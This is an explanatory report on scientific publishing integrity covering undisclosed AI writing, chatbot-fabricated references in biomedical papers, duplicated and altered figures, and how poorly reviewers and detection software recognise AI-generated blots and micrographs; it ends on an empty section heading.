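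### Language help and disclosure

These figures measure the use of AI, not fraud. An author who had a chatbot correct the grammar of a sound paper counts the same as one who had it invent a study. Gray thinks most uses may be harmless polishing or translation.

The best argument for allowing AI help is that scientists everywhere have to publish in English, and a researcher in Seoul with excellent results may struggle to describe them as fluently as a colleague in London. Chatbots translate and edit cheaply and quickly, and the estimates by country suggest that the people who need this help most use it most. Bu told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that researchers "are voting with their keyboards" because the tools help them overcome language barriers.

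Gray agrees that this help is valuable if authors check the result, but argues that they should have to disclose using it. A reader who notices signs of AI in a paper without a declaration can't know whether a chatbot translated the text or made it up, and may reasonably assume the worst. Many journals already require every paper to include a statement on conflicts of interest, even if there are none, and Gray would require the same for AI use. Some authors who would leave out a declaration would hesitate to sign a false one. He would also end the exemption for copyediting. About 80% of authors who disclose AI use report proofreading or editing and only 3.5% report generating text, although surveys suggest that generating text is more common.

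Alex Glynn, who runs the Academ-AI catalogue, also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure, because the term has no clear limits. Authors who don't disclose AI use for fear of harsher scrutiny are cautious, according to He and Bu, but Glynn told Bradford he "would describe it as a lie". The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* does not ask for declarations, because its staff can't check them consistently.

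The two arguments are compatible as long as editors do not penalise authors for declaring AI use. If they do, a disclosure rule mainly harms the people who obey it. COPE decided in 2025 to list undisclosed AI involvement as a ground for retraction, which gives authors a reason to disclose it. But so many recent papers show signs of AI that journals could hardly apply this to every undeclared use.

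### References that do not exist

Unlike marker words, references can show whether the author checked what the chatbot wrote, because a reader can look up whether a cited work exists. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), earlier studies found that 30 to 69% of the references that language models produce on biomedical topics are fabricated. An author who looked up each reference would notice the fabricated ones, so those that reach print, like the 18 in the *PLOS ONE* paper on blended learning, suggest that nobody looked them up.

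In *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), their sample contained 2,471,758 papers published in the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Those papers had 125.6 million references, and the audit covered the 97.1 million with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

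For each of these, the system looked up the paper the identifier belongs to and compared its details with those in the reference. If they did not match, filters removed harmless differences such as shortened titles. The system then searched PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases for the work. It recorded a reference error if it found the work under another identifier, and classified the reference as fabricated if it found nothing in any of them.

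In total, 2,810 papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one rose tenfold in about three years, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The twelvefold increase often given in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

Of the affected papers, 91% had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In a 2025 article on surgery to redirect urine after bladder removal, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. These fitted the narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and had believable dates. The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles, which summarise other research and often guide doctors, than in other papers.

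The audit can't show why a reference is false. Topaz's team found patterns that suggest paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The rate of fabricated references began to climb steeply in mid-2024. The team attributes this timing to the spread of chatbots in 2023 and the months a paper takes to appear. But marker words were already rising in PubMed Central in early 2023, so publication delays can't be the full explanation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found the same late rise and suggest that authors first used chatbots to edit their text and only began using them to find references when AI search tools arrived.

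### How many did the audit miss?

Topaz's team estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. They did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that the team had validated the approach on 500 records but that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

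The audit probably missed many invented references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could find an invented reference only if a person or a publisher's software had attached an identifier that didn't belong to it. The audit excluded the 23% of references without identifiers, where inventions are more likely. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article described finding over 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as co-authors.

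Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with a different method. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and tried to match each title to a real work. Some references to real works fail to match because of typing errors, obscure sources or similar problems, and the share of references that failed was fairly stable before 2023. They treated that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess since then as invented.

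For August 2025 alone, they estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central, twice as many as Topaz's team found in over three years. They estimated 146,932 across all four collections in 2025. The method has the opposite weakness to the Lancet audit, because it does not confirm that any particular reference is invented, and anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would inflate the result. But the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, so AI is the most likely cause of much of it.

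*Nature* published a third estimate in April 2026. According to Retraction Watch, it found that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid AI-generated references. This falls between the other two estimates when they are applied to all journal articles, which Gray's data imply number about six million a year. If the Lancet audit's rate for 2025 held in every field, some 13,000 articles would have an invented reference. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one had risen by 2 percentage points or more in every collection, which would mean at least 120,000. Both calculations are rough because fields differ, but they suggest that between a fraction of a percent and a few percent of recent papers are affected, far fewer than show signs of AI writing.

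All these surveys cover only citations of works that do not exist. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations of real works are a "bigger and more important problem". An automatic search can show whether a paper exists, but someone has to read it to check whether it supports the claim.

### What happened to the affected papers

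Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented ones were still there. Reviewers do not usually look up every reference, and long before chatbots, about a quarter of references in medical journals contained some error. The most influential journals did better than the rest and the least influential did worse, but among the others a journal's standing made no consistent difference.

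Journals had also done little after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers when the team checked, which leaves about 45 with a correction, retraction or other response. Many of the papers were only months old, and in most cases probably nobody had told the journal about the fake citations, so the figure doesn't show how journals respond to complaints.

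Experts disagree about how journals should respond to invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, wrote in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. They hope this would make other authors check more carefully. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the response should depend on how much the study's results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees with Resnik and thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental references, which he believes are often honest mistakes.

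Resnik's position is closer to COPE's principle that papers should be retracted because they are unreliable, not as punishment. A made-up reference in the introduction does not make a laboratory measurement wrong. But a review article relies on its references as evidence, so a few invented ones can undermine its conclusions.

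## How common are duplicated and altered figures?

In the best-known survey of published figures, 3.8% of the biomedical papers checked contained a picture that had been used to represent two different experiments or had apparently been altered. Later surveys have mostly found higher rates, up to 40% in one small field. The surveys differ in which papers they include, what they count as a problem and whether they compare each paper with others. None measures fraud, because authors often duplicate a picture by mistake.

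### Blots, micrographs and three kinds of duplication

Most of these pictures are western blots or micrographs. A western blot tests for a particular protein. A researcher loads samples side by side into a slab of gel, and an electric current pulls their proteins through it, small ones faster than large ones. Each sample has its own column, called a lane. Antibodies that stick to the protein then make it visible as a band, and a stronger band means more of the protein. A micrograph is a photograph taken through a microscope, for instance of stained tissue.

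Sleuths often start with these pictures because they can check them without laboratory records. The image specialist Mike Rossner gives another reason in MDedge's *Alzheimer’s Research Has an Integrity Problem, Claim Investigators*, saying that "the images are the data" and the words are only the author's interpretation.

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) sorted the problems they found into three classes. If a paper had problems in more than one class, they counted it under the most serious.

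| Class | What the figure shows | Share of problem papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The same picture appears twice, with labels for different experiments | 29% |
| Repositioned | Two pictures overlap, because one is a shifted, rotated or mirrored version of the other | 46% |
| Altered | Single bands, lanes or cells appear more than once, or a patch covers part of the picture | 25% |

A simple duplication is the easiest to make by accident, since an author only has to pick the same file twice. The most common example is a reused loading control. Loading controls are bands of a protein such as beta-actin, which researchers expect to find in similar amounts in every sample, so equal bands show that each lane received the same amount of material. These controls look much alike, so authors mix them up. Some may also borrow one from another experiment because they never ran the right control.

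Repositioning usually takes more effort, but it can also be accidental. A researcher who takes several overlapping photographs of one slide may mislabel one as showing a different slide. Copying one band to another place in the same blot is much harder to explain as an accident.

Bik and colleagues did not count a control image that appeared with several blots if the blots came from one experiment, since the same control can properly be shown with each. They also ignored signs that someone had joined lanes from different parts of a gel or covered a smudge in an empty area. Some journals forbid both practices, but neither necessarily misrepresents the result.

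### How screeners find a match

Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist with an unusual talent for spotting repeated patterns, first checked every paper by eye. When something looked familiar, she adjusted the colours in Preview, the image viewer on Apple computers. The Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on* guide to image manipulation recommends the same technique, because changing the brightness or contrast can reveal edits, such as a pasted patch whose background differs slightly from its surroundings. Her two co-authors then examined each suspect figure independently. A paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the papers she had picked out.

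A screener can compare the figures within a single paper by eye, but comparing a figure with every other figure in the literature requires software. A common technique is to pick out distinctive points in each picture and describe the area around each point with numbers that barely change when the picture is rotated or resized. The software then searches for other pictures with the same cluster of points and shows the screener the two matching regions side by side.

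A program also needs a rule for how different two pictures can be and still count as the same. In *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, Bucci (2018) counted two pictures as the same if they differed only in scale, rotation, stretching, cropping, contrast or brightness, or in one small region covering at most 5% of the area. His software processed 4,778 images in about half an hour.

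Imagetwin, a commercial program launched in 2022, looks for repeats within a figure, between a paper's figures, and between the paper and a database of about 75 million published images. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) began using it in 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff check its results. An image specialist looks at each match, then lays one picture over the other in Photoshop, in a mode that subtracts their colours so that identical pictures leave solid black. Staff contact the authors only if these checks confirm the match.

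Two pictures can match perfectly for a legitimate reason, so someone still has to read the labels and methods to find out whether they should be different. During ASM's trial, the Imagetwin software could not find problems in graphs or line drawings. It can also match a figure to another paper only if that paper is in its database.

### One paper in 25

Bik, Casadevall and Fang examined 20,621 research papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014 and found problematic figures in 782 (3.8%). All the papers contained the term "Western blot", so the rate applies to papers that use this kind of evidence, not to biomedical papers in general.

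The rate was below 2% until 2002, rose to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%. Image-editing software made both mistakes and manipulation easier, and authors increasingly assembled their own figures instead of working with a professional photographer. Part of the rise may not be real, because older figures often have a lower resolution, which can hide duplication.

Rates varied far more between journals than between years. The rate was 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology* and 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects every manuscript for manipulated images before publication. This suggests that inspection helps, although strict journals may also attract careful authors and deter careless ones. Journals with higher citation scores had somewhat lower rates, but the link was weak, and Bucci found no such link in his own sample.

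Authors with one problem paper often had others. Bik and colleagues took 559 problem papers, checked 2,425 other papers by their first and last authors, and found duplications in 11.1%, about three times the normal rate. Either bad filing habits or dishonesty in a laboratory would produce this pattern.

The 3.8% is probably too low for papers of this kind, because Bik and colleagues did not look for images reused from other papers and could not estimate how many duplications they missed.

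### One journal goes back over its papers

Two years later, the same three researchers joined staff and editors of ASM to find out what caused such figures. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) checked 960 papers published in ASM's journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* from 2009 to 2016 and found duplications in 59, or 6.1%. When the journal published its first two retractions and eight corrections, none of the ten papers had been flagged on PubPeer, according to The Scientist.

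The journal asked the authors for their original data and examined it with forensic software. It corrected 41 of the 59 papers, retracted five and took no action on 13. An earlier preprint by Bik and colleagues counted 42 corrections and 12 papers with no action. The team explained in Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018) that, of those 12, two came from laboratories that had closed, four had been resolved by correspondence, and six were over six years old. ASM did not investigate older papers, partly because US funders require researchers to keep records for only three years after a grant's final report.

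So the journal treated most of the duplications as correctable errors. Casadevall told Science Chronicle (*About 35,000 papers may need retraction for doctored images*, 2018) that most seemed to him to be honest mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 survey, in which he and his co-authors wrote that at least half of the problem papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation.

The journal's results are better evidence about intent than the 2016 judgement, which was based on appearance alone, because the journal heard the authors' explanations and saw their data. But the results are not conclusive, since Bik told Retraction Watch that the team had believed authors who said a duplication was a mistake. An author who could supply a suitable replacement picture would normally get a correction, whether or not the original had been a mistake. The 41 corrections therefore show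 that most of the papers could be repaired, but only suggest that most of the authors were honest.

The team also found that resolving a problem in a published paper took an average of six hours of staff time. In a two-month trial, the journal screened 83 accepted manuscripts before publication and found image concerns in 12, which took about 30 minutes each. Screening before publication saves time, but probably less than these numbers imply, because Amy Kullas, who managed publication ethics at ASM, told Retraction Watch that the 30 minutes covered only the image specialists' time and not the editors'.

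ASM's later figures are up to ten hours after publication and an average of 1.5 hours before it. Comparing a maximum with an average also overstates the benefit of early screening.

### Do 35,000 papers need to be retracted?

In the extrapolation that made the 2018 study famous, Bik and colleagues multiplied the number of publications PubMed indexed from 2009 to 2016 by the share of papers with a problem image in the 2016 survey, and then by the share of such papers that deserved retraction.

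8,778,928 × 3.8% × 10.6% ≈ 35,000

The 10.6% appears to be five retractions out of the 47 papers on which the journal had acted. Dividing by all 59 papers instead gives 8.5%, which lowers the total to about 28,000. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only five retractions. The team gave a range of 1.5 to 19.8% for the rate and 6,584 to 86,911 for the total. The range for the total seems to be a mistake, because it is correct only if 5% of papers have a problem image. Using 3.8% gives a range of about 5,000 to 66,000.

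A bigger difficulty is that the 3.8% came from papers that mention western blots, while the 8.8 million publications include reviews, letters and studies without any photographs. The authors acknowledged that this could make their total too high, according to Science Chronicle. In Bucci's survey of 1,364 papers drawn at random from PubMed Central, only 299, or 22%, contained an image of a gel of the kind used for western blots. If the 3.8% applies only to that share of the literature, the total falls to about 8,000.

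Correcting for other omissions would raise the number. Papers without blots can have duplicated micrographs, and neither of Bik's surveys covered graphs, tables or pictures reused from other papers. As a rough check, the Retraction Watch Database had 8,002 entries by October 2024 with an image problem among the reasons, though these cover papers from all years. A total in the thousands is well supported. The figure of 35,000 is possible but is not a measurement.

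### What screening with software has found

ASM tested Imagetwin at all 15 of its journals for a year from March 2023. Staff screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts and found image concerns in 410. Of these, 248 had duplications, 125 had lanes joined without acknowledgement, and 37 had only part of an image enhanced.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplication in 9.4% of the manuscripts that were screened, which is the better rate to compare with the 3.8% in Bik's 2016 survey. They report a rate of 3.9% and conclude that duplication has not risen since that survey, but they calculate this rate by dividing the 248 manuscripts with duplication by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those that staff did not screen because they had no suitable images. The higher rate among screened manuscripts doesn't necessarily mean that authors now duplicate images more often, because software detects repeats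 that a person would miss, and the trial also counted control images that authors had reused on purpose without saying so.

The trial is also the best recent evidence that many matches are honest mistakes. Authors had often forgotten to replace a placeholder image or taken the wrong file from a badly labelled folder. Most were unaware of the problem and glad to hear of it before publication. ASM withdrew its acceptance of only six manuscripts, whose authors could not explain the images or produce the original data. Here too the staff relied partly on what authors told them.

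A group at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found a much worse problem in one field. They had planned to review animal studies of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet doctors had no effective treatment for patients. The group found this implausible and started checking the images in the studies.

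In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 80 out of 608 papers by eye, then ran all 608 through the image-checking software Imagetwin. Because the software's database might not include every paper in the field, they also had the company compare the 608 papers with one another. They judged 243 papers (40%) problematic, and 239 of these had image problems. In 133 papers, an image overlapped with one in a different paper.

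By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers and retracted 19. Aquarius and colleagues accept that a mistake is hard to tell from misconduct in any one case, but they argue that so many problems at so many institutions cannot all be honest mistakes. They want every problematic paper investigated as possible misconduct. That is a reasonable ground for investigating, though not for assuming guilt. Seven other papers they initially flagged turned out to be acceptable.

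Of the 453 papers with a corresponding author in China, 47% were problematic, compared with 30% of the 101 with one in the United States. Some papers count in both groups. The 2016 survey found a similar gap in *PLOS ONE*, where papers from China and India had problem images almost twice as often as expected from their share of papers. But the American rate in the haemorrhage studies is far above any rate in that survey, so the authors' countries cannot be the main reason so many of these studies were problematic.

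Depression research has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews*, Berrío and Kalliokoski found that images suggesting gross error or manipulation were common in animal studies of depression. Aquarius and colleagues cite rates of 19% for that field, 16% for the journal *Toxicology Reports* and over 25% for the journal *Bioengineered*. Retraction Watch's news round-up of 22 August 2026 included an item on duplicated images in Alzheimer's papers. MDedge reports that most PubPeer criticism concerns images, mainly western blots.

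Some review teams now screen papers before using them. For *Translational relevance of animal models available on brain arteriovenous malformations*, a 2026 review of research on tangled blood vessels in the brain, one author ran every included paper through the image-checking software Imagetwin. The team decided in advance to take no data from a paper that a journal had retracted or was still investigating.

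### Why the rates differ

| Survey | Papers | Method | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bik and colleagues, 40 journals | 20,621 that mention western blots | By eye | 3.8% |
| Bucci, random sample | 1,364 of all kinds | Software, then an expert | 5.7% |
| Bik and colleagues, one journal | 960 | By eye | 6.1% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, 15 journals | 2,627 accepted manuscripts with suitable images | Software, then staff | 9.4% |
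| Aquarius and colleagues, one field | 608 animal studies | Software and by eye | 40% |

The rate can differ several-fold depending on which papers are counted. Bucci flagged 78 papers, or 5.7% of his whole sample. But 65 of them had suspect gel images, and only 299 papers in the sample had any gel images, so the rate among papers with gel images was 21.7%.

Estimates also depend on which duplications count as problems. Morten Oksvold reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. When Bik and colleagues checked 427 papers from the same journals, they found problems in 6.8%. Many of Oksvold's cases were images used twice to represent the same experiment, which Bik's team did not consider wrong.

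Comparing papers with each other also raises the rate, but it cannot fully explain the 40% in the haemorrhage studies. Between 102 and 141 of those papers had overlaps within the paper itself, so a search like Bik's could have found problems in 17 to 23% of them, still more than four times her result. Better detection may explain some of the remaining difference, but the rest is probably real. Aquarius and colleagues suspect that dishonest authors exploited a fast-growing field with few people able to spot bad work. They also chose the field because it already looked suspicious, so their rate is not an estimate for medicine as a whole.

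Paper mills may explain why duplicated and altered figures are so much more common in some fields than others, since a mill can reuse the same pictures. In *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha examined 2,078 retracted papers that had image problems and a discussion on PubPeer. They attributed 47% of the retractions to paper mills. In 60% of cases the picture had also appeared in another paper, which a search within single papers would miss. Duplication was a cause in 88% of cases, and only one case involved an image made by a computer or AI.

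These shares cover only the papers that people caught. It is easy to show an editor that a blot is duplicated, but a well-made fake has no matching image to compare it with, so the one AI case is weak evidence of how many such images journals have published.

### Modern type in documents from the 1950s

Image problems also occur outside biology and take forms other than duplication. On 1 December 2026 the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, retracted a 2019 paper by Michela Giorcelli of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on a programme that trained Italian managers after the Second World War. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026), the paper concluded that firms that sent managers to America had more lasting productivity gains than firms that only bought American machinery. Other researchers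 had cited the paper hundreds of times.

The journal began to investigate in early 2025, after the economist Davide Cantoni raised concerns. Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, a comment with the same main title as Giorcelli's paper, describes a search of the archives and earlier histories that the paper had cited. The paper said that 1,275 managers went on study trips and that the programme was limited to five provinces. Cantoni found no evidence for either claim and could not locate the records on the firms and people who took part.

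In response, Giorcelli supplied images of documents said to date from the 1950s. Cantoni noticed curly quotation marks and evenly thick strokes, which typewriters of the time could not normally produce. The letters in one image matched a computer font.

The editor questioned Giorcelli about the images, was not satisfied with the answers, and hired a font specialist. According to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026), the specialist concluded that nine of the ten images contained at least some digital-era text, and that someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor also obtained the original sources for two images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had provided.

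Duplication software would not have caught these images, because it looks for pictures that resemble each other and these were wrong for their date. The journal also received them only after someone had questioned the paper. A reader exposed the problem by going to the archives and asking to see the evidence.

Giorcelli contests the retraction. According to the notice, the paper was retracted because the editor lost confidence in the results, not because of a finding of misconduct. The editor has informed UCLA, which declined to comment. The university has a six-year limit on investigating research misconduct but makes exceptions, for example if a researcher has repeated the disputed claims more recently.

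## Can readers recognise a figure made by AI?

Readers can spot AI-made figures that contain obvious nonsense, a few of which journals have published, but they are much worse at recognising a good fake. In an experiment published in October 2026, 24 experienced researchers judged whether blots and tumour photographs were real, and they were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Detection software is also unreliable, and some of it flags many genuine pictures.

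### The rat and the bicycle

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of research on the stem cells that produce sperm. One figure showed a rat with a penis taller than its body. Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* lists some of its labels, including "testtomcels" and "dck". The authors had stated next to the picture that they made it with Midjourney, an image generator. The journal retracted the article three days after publication, explaining in *Retraction* (2024) that it fell short of the journal's standards of editorial and scientific rigour.

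One reviewer raised concerns about the figures before publication and asked for changes, according to the publisher's statement as summarised by Japan's National Diet Library in *Frontiers社、AIによって生成された図を掲載した論文記事を撤回* (2024). The authors did not make the changes, and the journal published the article anyway.

*Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published a similar figure on 19 November 2025, in a paper on diagnosing autism with AI. The paper's first figure included a bicycle with a strange seat, a parent whose body had fused with a slab of concrete, and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". The journal's editor-in-chief told the newsletter No Breakthroughs, for *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, that two independent reviewers had supported acceptance after two rounds of review. He blamed human error. The journal took nine days to add a warning to the article, according to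 Emory University's *Medical Frymbial*. According to a note dated 8 December on the preprint, *Bridging the Gap* (2025), the journal had by then retracted the paper.

A nonsensical figure does not prove that the rest of a paper is nonsense. Nick Erickson, one of the people listed online as responsible for the AI model used in the autism paper, glanced at the paper for the newsletter No Breakthroughs. He thought it described the model wrongly but that the model was a reasonable choice for a dataset of 120 cases. PubPeer commenters suspected that some references did not exist, but the newsletter's writer found them. Springer Nature still had concerns about the paper's methods as well as its figure.

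Both pictures were illustrations, which many journals let authors make with AI if they disclose it. *AI-Generated Figures in Academic Publishing* (Chen, 2026) found that in January 2026 PLOS ONE and MDPI had few restrictions beyond disclosure, while Cell Press barred AI from figures that present data unless the journal had reviewed its use. Data figures need stricter rules because a blot or micrograph is itself the evidence for a result.

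### Why duplication software misses new images

An AI-generated blot isn't copied from an existing image, so duplication software has nothing to match it with. The image specialist Mike Rossner told the magazine Chemistry World that tampering in Photoshop tends to leave random straight lines and repeated patches, and that AI-generated images lack these signs.

Software that detects reused images can still catch a forger who uses one generated picture twice, and it might match an altered picture to a published source. But a paper mill that generates a new image for every manuscript would avoid the reuse that has exposed many mill papers.

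### The ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

AI can also alter a small part of a real photograph. On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a short item about an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. The photograph showed black casts that doctors had removed from his airways, with a tape measure above them.

A PubPeer commenter noticed that the measuring tape pictured in a *New England Journal of Medicine* case study seemed to start at 30 or 40, and that the legible numbers after 30 ran 1, 3, 4, 9. The journal retracted the case study on 29 April, 11 days after publication. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) quotes the notice, in which the authors admit using an AI tool to move the ruler to the top of the picture. They wrote that they had not known the journal's policies on image manipulation.

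One of the two authors, Xiangdong Mu, told Retraction Watch that the patient was critically ill and that someone had hurriedly put the ruler down crooked. Mu said they had only adjusted its position to make the picture neater and had changed no clinical information. AI could easily have fixed the numbers too, Mu said, but they left them alone "to keep all data authentic and traceable". They had sent the raw images to the journal. Tangermann reports in *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper* that they declined to show the original to the news site Futurism, and said they had drafted their retraction statement following the journal's suggestions.

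This defence is only partly convincing. Moving or straightening a strip of the photograph would have left the ruler's numbers in order, so the tool must have redrawn at least part of the ruler. Readers cannot tell from the published picture whether the tool redrew anything else. Some people on social media thought the photograph showed too many lung segments, but only a comparison with the original could show whether they were right.

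A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article thought this looked like an honest mistake and suggested that a correction with the unaltered photograph might have been more proportionate. COPE's preference for correcting small errors partly supports that view. If the original photograph differs only in the ruler, the retraction has removed a true case report from the literature.

Another reader asked how anyone could trust the rest of the picture if the authors had used AI on its measuring scale. In *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research*, Monnerat argues that using AI is not automatically a problem but hiding it is, and that authors should treat scientific images as evidence even when they only want to move a ruler. The photograph was most of the evidence in this item. COPE's guidelines allowed the journal to retract the item because the authors had not disclosed their use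 of AI, but if the originals confirmed the authors' account, a correction would have given readers more information.

### Experiments with scientists and students

In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed 816 students at German universities 16 pictures of mouse kidney tissue, eight real and eight made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Students with experience of tissue images classified 69.3% correctly, and those without it 54.5%. Only ten of the 526 experienced students got all 16 right.

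Most of these "experts" were undergraduates, so a practising pathologist might do better. But the students knew that some of the pictures were fake, and peer reviewers usually don't get that warning. The generator could also have made much better fakes. Hartung and colleagues trained it on three real images for some fakes and 15 for others, and the students already found the 15-image fakes harder to classify correctly than real tissue.

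In 2025 a group led from Dresden and Melbourne ran a similar test with electron microscope pictures of nanomaterials. They showed 250 scientists six pairs of pictures, each with one real and one made with ChatGPT. The fakes included a material of twisted tubes that the group named "nano-cheetos". Chemistry World reports that telling real from fake was essentially impossible, even for experts. This is weaker evidence than the kidney experiment because the survey used only six pairs and was part of a commentary that idw's *The Rising Danger of AI-Generated Images in Nanomaterials Science* (2025) describes as a "conversation starter".

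The October 2026 experiment is more worrying because the fakes reversed the results of real studies. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 published pictures of western blots and of tumours grown under the skin, and had ChatGPT Images 2.0 change each one to make it appear to show the opposite trend. They then mixed the altered pictures with the originals. All 24 participants had doctorates and more than five years of research experience, and had worked as peer reviewers.

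On average, participants recognised 38.5% of the fakes. They also called 38.5% of the real pictures fake, so overall their judgements did not distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues discarded unconvincing fakes before the test, as a real forger would, so the result does not show how often a forger's first attempt would succeed.

How easily people spot a fake depends heavily on the generator. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher to inspect blots from several programs. The three experts missed 81% of the 75 fakes from a generator built specially for blots, but only about 10% of those from two other programs and none from a third. When asked about details, they found something unrealistic in 44% of the specialised generator's blots, though they had identified only 19% as fake. A reviewer who checks whether each band makes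 biological sense may therefore notice more than one who asks whether the picture looks artificial. Such checks can also mislead because, as Shao and colleagues point out, faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges all occur in genuine blots.

### How well detectors work

A detector of AI images scores how likely it is that AI made a picture. It can miss a fake or raise a false alarm about a genuine picture. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 real ones published in 2015. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, tested nine research detectors on figures of many kinds, mostly from papers about AI. Shao and colleagues tested six detectors on their own blots. The table gives the range across the detectors in each test.

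| Test | Source of the fakes | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosselin | ChatGPT with DALL-E 3 | 19–96% | 13–58% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro | 0.2–15% | 0–11% |
| Shao and colleagues | GAN-Blot, fakes checked by hand | 0–19% | 0–34% |

In the last two tests, the detectors with the fewest false alarms mostly had so few because they labelled almost every image real. One detector in Shao's test did worse than guessing, because it flagged 34% of the cropped laboratory blots and only 19% of the fakes.

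Cropping an image can also change a detector's results. Is It AI?, the most sensitive detector Gosselin tested, caught 46 of the 48 fakes and wrongly flagged 22 real blots. When he cropped the same blots from four lanes to two, it caught 28 fakes and wrongly flagged four real blots.

Luo and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on their altered pictures. The best, called AI or Not, scored the fake higher than the real picture in about 79% of possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This was clearly better than the human reviewers did, but Luo and colleagues considered it too weak for an editor to rely on.

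Training a detector on scientific figures makes it much more accurate, at least on figures from the generators used in training. After Hu and colleagues trained the detector Effort on figures from both of their generators, it caught 93 to 96% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the real figures. When they trained it on figures from Nano Banana Pro alone, it caught 98% of that generator's fakes but only 28% of those from GPT-image-1.5. Saving the test figures as high-quality JPEG files cut the overall accuracy of the detector trained on both generators from 96% to 72%.

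Detectors made for blots have had the same difficulty with new generators. Mandelli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, reported good accuracy on the fakes available at the time. Shao and colleagues ran two later blot detectors on their new fakes. One gave the fakes much the same scores as real blots, and the other had a median accuracy of 49.5% across 120 settings.

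Publishers mostly use the commercial programs Proofig and Imagetwin, which have had only a few, very small public tests on generated images. Shao and colleagues submitted the examples from one of their figures to both, and neither flagged any. When Rossner ran Proofig on the nanomaterials article, it missed the fakes, but it flagged one figure when the company's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, ran it. Kolodkin-Gal told Chemistry World that the company tunes the program to give very few false alarms, to avoid unfair accusations, and accepts that it will miss some fakes.

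When fake blots are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 blots, of which 50 are fake. At the rates Gosselin measured for four-lane blots, the detector Is It AI? would catch 48 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 4,560 real blots, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Even a detector that caught every fake and wrongly flagged only 1% of real blots would produce about 100 false alarms and 50 correct ones. An alarm can justify asking the authors for their data, but it is a poor basis for accusing them.

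### What raw data can settle

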